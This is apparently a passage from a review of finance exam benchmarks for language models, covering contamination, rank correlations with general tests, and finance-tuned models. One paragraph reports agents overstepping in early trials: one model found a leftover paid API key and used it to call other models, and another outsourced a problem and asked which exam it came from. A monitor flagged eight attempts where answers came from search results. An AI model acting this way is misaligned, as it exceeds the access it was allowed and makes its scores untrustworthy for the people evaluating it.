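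Picking the best of two or three harnesses after seeing the scores inflates the models' results, much as Hirano's choice of the best prompt did. When every model uses the same general harness, the gap between the best models of the two groups is 5.2 points with Terminus-2 and 5.3 with mini-SWE-agent. Tools can also lower scores. Claude scored about four points lower in its developer's harness than with no tools, and Kimi K2.6 scored 15 points lower.

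The models' tool use supports the finding about knowledge. In a sample of four models, the agents searched or read web pages in 56 to 66 percent of tasks and ran calculations in only 9 to 28 percent. They visited e-Gov, the government's database of laws, most often. On the accounting question about the renumbered rules, Claude requested the text in force on 1 April 2026, found the merged rules and answered correctly in all three runs. One run took 17 steps and 39 minutes.

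But better access to knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the largest gains. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and the two MiMo models gained the most, 23 to 30 points. They are also among the five models that most often ran out of space while reasoning. A model that works in short steps and writes its answer to a file may finish more often. Counting how many of the gains came from previously unanswered questions would separate the two effects.

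### Checking for looked-up answers

The exams were public when the models took them, so a web search could turn up the answers. The instructions forbade this, and another model, GPT-6 Luna, checked a record of every attempt. It flagged 8 of the 11,556 attempts with Terminus-2, and Sugiura and colleagues scored these as zero. In each case, the answer had appeared in a search result and the model gave it, though none of the searches was for an answer key.

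Luna was given only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each result, so it would have missed an answer in the middle of a long page, and the true number may be higher. Sugiura and colleagues also audited the other harnesses but give counts only for Terminus-2. Even so, eight attempts are far too few to affect the results, and the true number would have to be many times higher to explain gains of 10 to 30 points.

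Early trials, which don't count towards the results, showed why such checks are necessary. Sugiura and colleagues had mistakenly left out the images for an inheritance tax question and left a key to a paid model service on the test computer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the key and used it to have Google's models read formulas and diagrams it had downloaded. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 59 calls to other models, sent one of them the whole problem to solve and asked which past or mock exam the question came from. The instructions didn't yet forbid such calls, so this wasn't clearly cheating, but a score obtained this way would partly reflect the other models' work.

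### How long the exams stay new

Developers report a knowledge cutoff for only three of the 12 models, and all six exams took place after those dates. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, less than four weeks before the accountants' exam. Developers define cutoffs differently and may train a model further on later text, so Sugiura and colleagues don't treat the dates as proof that the models hadn't seen the exams.

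Release dates are better evidence of whether a model trained on the exams. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so neither could have trained on the August tax exam before release. Claude's tax score, the highest of all, is therefore very unlikely to come from memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, came out in October, when all the papers were public. It beat Kimi K3 by 5 to 7 points on the three May exams but not on tax. General improvement could explain this, or the extra training may have included the May papers. Testing both models on the next sittings would help distinguish these explanations.

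Anyone can now train a model on the 209 items that include answers. Adding new sittings would address this, and it takes little work because each exam needs so little checking. A new exam may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in score between editions won't necessarily reflect a change in the models. For the accountants' exam, researchers could get around this by using the FSA's tables to compare a model's rank among the candidates at each sitting.

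New sittings won't remove the other limit, which Sugiura and colleagues call saturation. The two best models already score about 96 percent or more on every exam except tax, so the easier exams can't separate them. Sugiura and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, keeping only the hardest questions from future editions. As with FinExam-10K, selecting the questions that models got wrong would also pick up faulty ones, such as the misprinted questions in the 2026 tax exam, which a tax accountant would have to remove.

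## Finance exam scores beside general knowledge tests

Scores on tests of other subjects help show how much a high score on an exam like those in JFinBench reflects financial knowledge in particular. If a finance exam ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge test, it adds little to a comparison of them, though it can still show which rules a model doesn't know.

### What MMLU and C-Eval contain

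*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. University students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for exams such as the US medical licensing test. Others come from undergraduate courses or from exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books.

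*C-Eval* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) did much the same in Chinese, with 13,948 questions in 52 subjects from middle school to professional level. Most came from free mock exams, and some came from past papers of leading Chinese universities, shared by students. About 2,000 were practice questions for the graduate entrance exam, used with permission from a commercial site. Most papers on Chinese finance benchmarks don't mention getting permission. C-Eval avoided official national exams because copies are widely available online. FinEval later gave a similar reason for using mock exams and followed much of C-Eval's method.

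General tests and finance benchmarks draw on the same kinds of material and differ mainly in how much finance they cover. C-Eval has 497 questions for the Chinese CPA exam, 497 for tax accountants, 557 on college economics and 339 on business administration, which together make up about one question in seven. It has no subject on securities, banking, insurance or actuarial work.

MMLU has one subject tied to a finance qualification, professional accounting, which covers auditing, reporting, regulation and valuation. It also has high school economics, econometrics and a few business subjects, but nothing specifically on investment analysis or financial planning. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 114 test questions for econometrics, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) counts 1,534 for professional law. Law makes up 11 percent of the test and econometrics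 less than 1 percent, so failing every econometrics question would lower a model's overall score by less than one percentage point. A score of 80 percent on 114 questions has a 95 percent interval of about 73 to 87 percent, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

People without special knowledge score about the same on finance exams and general knowledge tests. Untrained online workers scored 34.5 percent on MMLU, and FinEval's undergraduates scored 35.1 percent on its academic questions. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 84.9 percent for FinEval's specialists. The MMLU estimate is rough because it uses the scores of the top 5 percent of exam candidates where available and an educated guess elsewhere.

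### An American and a Japanese accounting question

One MMLU accounting question is about Krete, an unmarried employee who owes $16,500 in federal income tax for the year. Her employer withheld $16,000. She paid $300 when she requested more time to file, and the rest when she filed two weeks later. The task is to find how much is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax. No US penalty of this kind applies if less than $1,000 is due after withholding, or if withholding covered at least 90 percent of the year's tax. Krete owed $500 after withholding, which had covered 97 percent, so the answer is $0. The $300 payment and the filing dates are distractions, and $500 is one of the wrong options.

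Hirano prints a translated question from the Japanese CPA exam that asks which two of four statements about audits are right. The first is that audits help managers account to shareholders for the money entrusted to them, and the second is that audits improve corporate governance by prompting companies to correct weak controls. The third lists special rules for accountants who audit listed companies. The fourth is that an accountant must audit a company's internal controls when it is newly listed, which is false because Japanese law exempts most newly listed companies from this audit for three years. The first two are right, and a student of auditing in any country would probably accept both. Since the options are pairs of statements, that student could answer correctly without knowing any Japanese law.

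The MMLU question depends more on national law than the Japanese one does. MMLU's accounting section partly tests American rules, so it is a poor guide to how well a model knows Japanese or Chinese ones. In their prompts, Hendrycks and colleagues name only the subject, while Huang and colleagues also say that the question concerns China. Neither prompt gives the date of the law, and older mock questions may have outdated answers because China cut its standard rate of value-added tax from 17 to 13 percent between 2018 and 2019.

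### Do finance exams rank models differently?

Huang and colleagues published scores by subject for four models, so C-Eval's finance subjects can be compared with the whole test. The scores are percentages from zero-shot, answer-only prompts.

| Model | All 52 subjects | CPA | Tax accountant | College economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 46.3 | 38.4 | 47.3 |
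| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 39.7 | 33.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude-instant | 40.6 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

The four models rank in the same order on the CPA questions as on the whole test, but the bottom two swap places on the tax and economics questions. All four did worse on both accountancy subjects than on the whole test, and GPT-4's tax score was close to its scores on the two law subjects (55.3 and 56.1). GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University trained on Chinese as well as English text, beat ChatGPT by about 10 points on the tour guide exam and 11 on Mao Zedong Thought. On the CPA questions it trailed ChatGPT by 6.6 points, close to its overall deficit of 7. More Chinese text evidently helped with history and politics but not with accounting.

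Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but FinEval's published scores allow a larger comparison. Besides the academic questions, Zhang and colleagues gave 19 models a set of questions adapted from SecEval, a test of computer security. InternLM2.5-20B has to be left out because its published academic average is wrong. For the other 18 models, the squared differences between the academic and security ranks add up to 76.5, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, but it follows from their table:

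$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 76.5}{18(18^2-1)} = 0.92$$

Knowing about malware doesn't help a model calculate a company's equity, so a correlation this high suggests that most of the difference between these models' finance exam scores is due to general ability, which comes from their size and the quality of their training. The correlation is weaker, at 0.61, among the eight models with the best academic scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first of the eight in finance and fourth in security, while the small Qwen2.5-7B was fifth in finance and last in security.

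Hirano compared the Japanese finance benchmark with Nejumi, a leaderboard of general Japanese tasks, and found that the rankings almost matched. The exception was nekomata-14b, which did much better in finance. Hirano suggests that the cause is its base model, Qwen-14B, because Alibaba says it trained the Qwen models on text from professional fields.

The scores fit this explanation. Qwen-14B and nekomata-14b both averaged 56.0 percent, so Rinna's extra training on Japanese text did not raise the average. The chat version of Qwen-7B scored 49.9 percent, almost as much as Meta's Llama-2-70B (50.2), which is ten times its size. Ordinary web pages contain a great deal of financial text, so Hirano goes too far in claiming that models outside the Qwen, nekomata and GPT families are known to have had none in their training. Qwen's developers more likely included a larger share of it, or more exam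 questions. Some of nekomata-14b's advantage may also be luck, because Hirano chose the best prompt.

*THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), from KBTG Labs, the research arm of a Thai bank's technology company, reports school and finance exam scores for the same three models, each with its reasoning mode off and on. The first model is Qwen3-8B. The second averages Qwen3-8B's parameters with those of a version trained on Thai text, and the third adds a version trained on finance to the average. The finance exams are a set of 1,032 questions from the first two CFA levels and Thailand's licensing exam for investment consultants. All scores are percentages.

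| Model | Reasoning | School, grade 9 | School, grade 12 | CFA | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 66.0 | 54.5 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| With Thai | off | 70.7 | 62.3 | 76.2 | 72.0 |
| With Thai and finance | off | 72.5 | 57.2 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 70.6 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| With Thai | on | 72.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| With Thai and finance | on | 77.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 84.0 |

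Across the six rows, the Spearman rank correlation between the CFA score and the average of the two school exams is 0.77. The consultant exam correlates more strongly with the school exams (0.88) than with the CFA (0.52). That would make sense if a Thai licensing exam, like a school exam, depends heavily on reading Thai and knowing Thailand. But the consultant exam has only 25 questions, each worth 4 points, and the six rows come from three closely related models. The correlations could change a lot with different questions.

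Rankings change much more when finance exams are compared with a test that isn't about knowledge. Sugiura and colleagues report that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2 percent. On JFinBench without tools, GPT-6 Astra leads by 10.2 points. They conclude that open-weight models have nearly caught up in fields that developers prioritise, such as coding, but still lack much specialised knowledge of Japanese finance.

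This comparison of two models can't show whether the missing knowledge is specific to Japanese finance or more general. There is some evidence that it is more general. Across the nine open-weight models, the correlation between JFinBench score and number of parameters is 0.82, and larger models can generally store more facts of every kind. But size doesn't fully explain the scores, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice as many parameters. Scores for the same models on a general knowledge test in Japanese would help to separate the two explanations.

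When a finance exam ranks models differently from general knowledge tests, the most likely reason is that the exam covers national rules, as GPT-OSS-120B's low score on the Chinese CPA exam in FIRE suggests.

### Does training on finance pay?

Zhang and colleagues tested five finance-tuned models on FinEval, and general models mostly scored higher. The ranks in the table are among the 18 models compared above.

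| Finance-tuned model | Parameters | Academic (%) | Rank | Security (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan3-70B | 70 billion | 55.2 | 9 | 74.4 | 8 |
| CFGPT2-7B | 7 billion | 53.9 | 13 | 65.1 | 14 |
| XuanYuan2-70B | 70 billion | 52.8 | 14 | 68.0 | 13 |
| DISC-FinLLM | 13 billion | 39.1 | 16 | 25.2 | 17 |
| FinGPT v3.1 | 6 billion | 25.3 | 18 | 22.7 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons why finance models do worse than the best general models. Developers usually make finance models by training a general model further, which can damage some of its abilities. The best general models are also stronger to begin with. Many finance models come from universities and small organisations that have little computing power and don't update their models. These developers typically use LoRA, which needs little computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and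 leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Measuring the value of finance training requires comparing each model with the one its developers started from, rather than with a strong general model. The FinEval table doesn't include that starting model for any of the five finance models. The ranks suggest that the training taught these models little finance, since none of them ranks more than one place higher or lower in finance than in computer security. FinGPT's academic score is no better than guessing, which is less surprising given that its developers tuned it mainly to classify the sentiment of financial news.

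The Thai results allow a fairer test, because the second and third models differ only in the finance component. With reasoning on, adding the finance component raised the CFA score from 82.0 to 85.2 percent, or 33 more correct answers out of 1,032. With reasoning off, the gain was about nine answers. KBTG Labs also used LoRA, in several rounds, so the method alone can't explain why other finance models did badly. The CFA questions are public, so some of the gain may come from overlap with the finance training material.

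Nie and colleagues found that finance training could help much more on CFinBench. YunShan-7B, a finance-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, beat general models many times its size. One explanation is that training on Chinese financial and legal text teaches rules that general models rarely encounter, and a benchmark of Chinese certificate exams mostly tests such rules. The answer-only prompts would have strengthened this effect, because the larger models couldn't use reasoning to make up for a rule they failed to recall.

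The other possible explanation is that Huawei, which made both YunShan and CFinBench, trained the model on the same mock exams it used to build the benchmark, or on similar ones. Testing YunShan and its base model on an exam held after both models were finished would show how much of the advantage is real.

Later finance-tuned models from large companies have led on FinEval and FIRE's exams by less than a point and on FLAME-Cer by about five points. The evidence that finance training helps is weaker for English exams. On FinExam-10K, the small finance-tuned ODA-Fin-RL-8B nearly matched GPT-4o but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17 points. Finance training seems to help most when developers start from a strong model and the exam tests one country's rules.

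### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and its smaller versions scored no better than guessing. In 2023 GPT-4, given five worked examples, scored 68.7 percent on C-Eval, a general knowledge test in Chinese. It scored 68.6 percent on FinEval, a Chinese finance test. LLM Reference's *C-Eval*, a page that tracks published scores for 19 models, lists DeepSeek-R1-Zero first with 92.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.7 percent on FinEval. FinEval scores have therefore approached the maximum almost as fast as C-Eval scores. The top C-Eval model dates from early 2025, which suggests that developers have largely stopped reporting C-Eval scores.

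Wrong answer keys lower the highest score that a model that knows the material can reach. Islam and colleagues cite a 6.5 percent error rate for MMLU. If all those errors were wrong keys, a model that knew every right answer would score 93.5 percent. C-Eval's published scores are consistent with 443 test questions for the CPA exam. At the same error rate, about 29 of them would have a wrong key, and a model that had memorised those keys could outscore one that knew accounting. Two models with scores of 91 and 93 percent would be only about nine questions apart.

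In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions. The wording of a memorised question should be unusually predictable to the model, so they checked whether GPT-3 did better on subjects with more predictable questions. It did slightly worse, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.56, and they concluded that it had not memorised the exact questions. They tested only one model, when the benchmark was new, and Xu and colleagues have since found many MMLU questions in training text.

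Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options five times. ChatGPT's average score fell only slightly, from 51.0 to 50.5 percent, so it hadn't simply memorized the answer letters.

Careful checking can bring the error rate in a finance benchmark well below MMLU's. The reviewers of FinExam-10K corrected only 0.35 percent of its answer keys, though they may have missed some errors. Questions with missing information are probably much more common in finance exams than in MMLU. Finance questions often depend on a case or a table, while MMLU's are mostly short and self-contained.

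Finance exams still have difficult material that most general tests lack, such as the tax essays in JFinBench and the long cases in INS-ActBench. Some general tests do ask for written answers. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (Zeng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced CG-Eval, which includes the Chinese CPA exam alongside medical and legal exams and scores the answers automatically.
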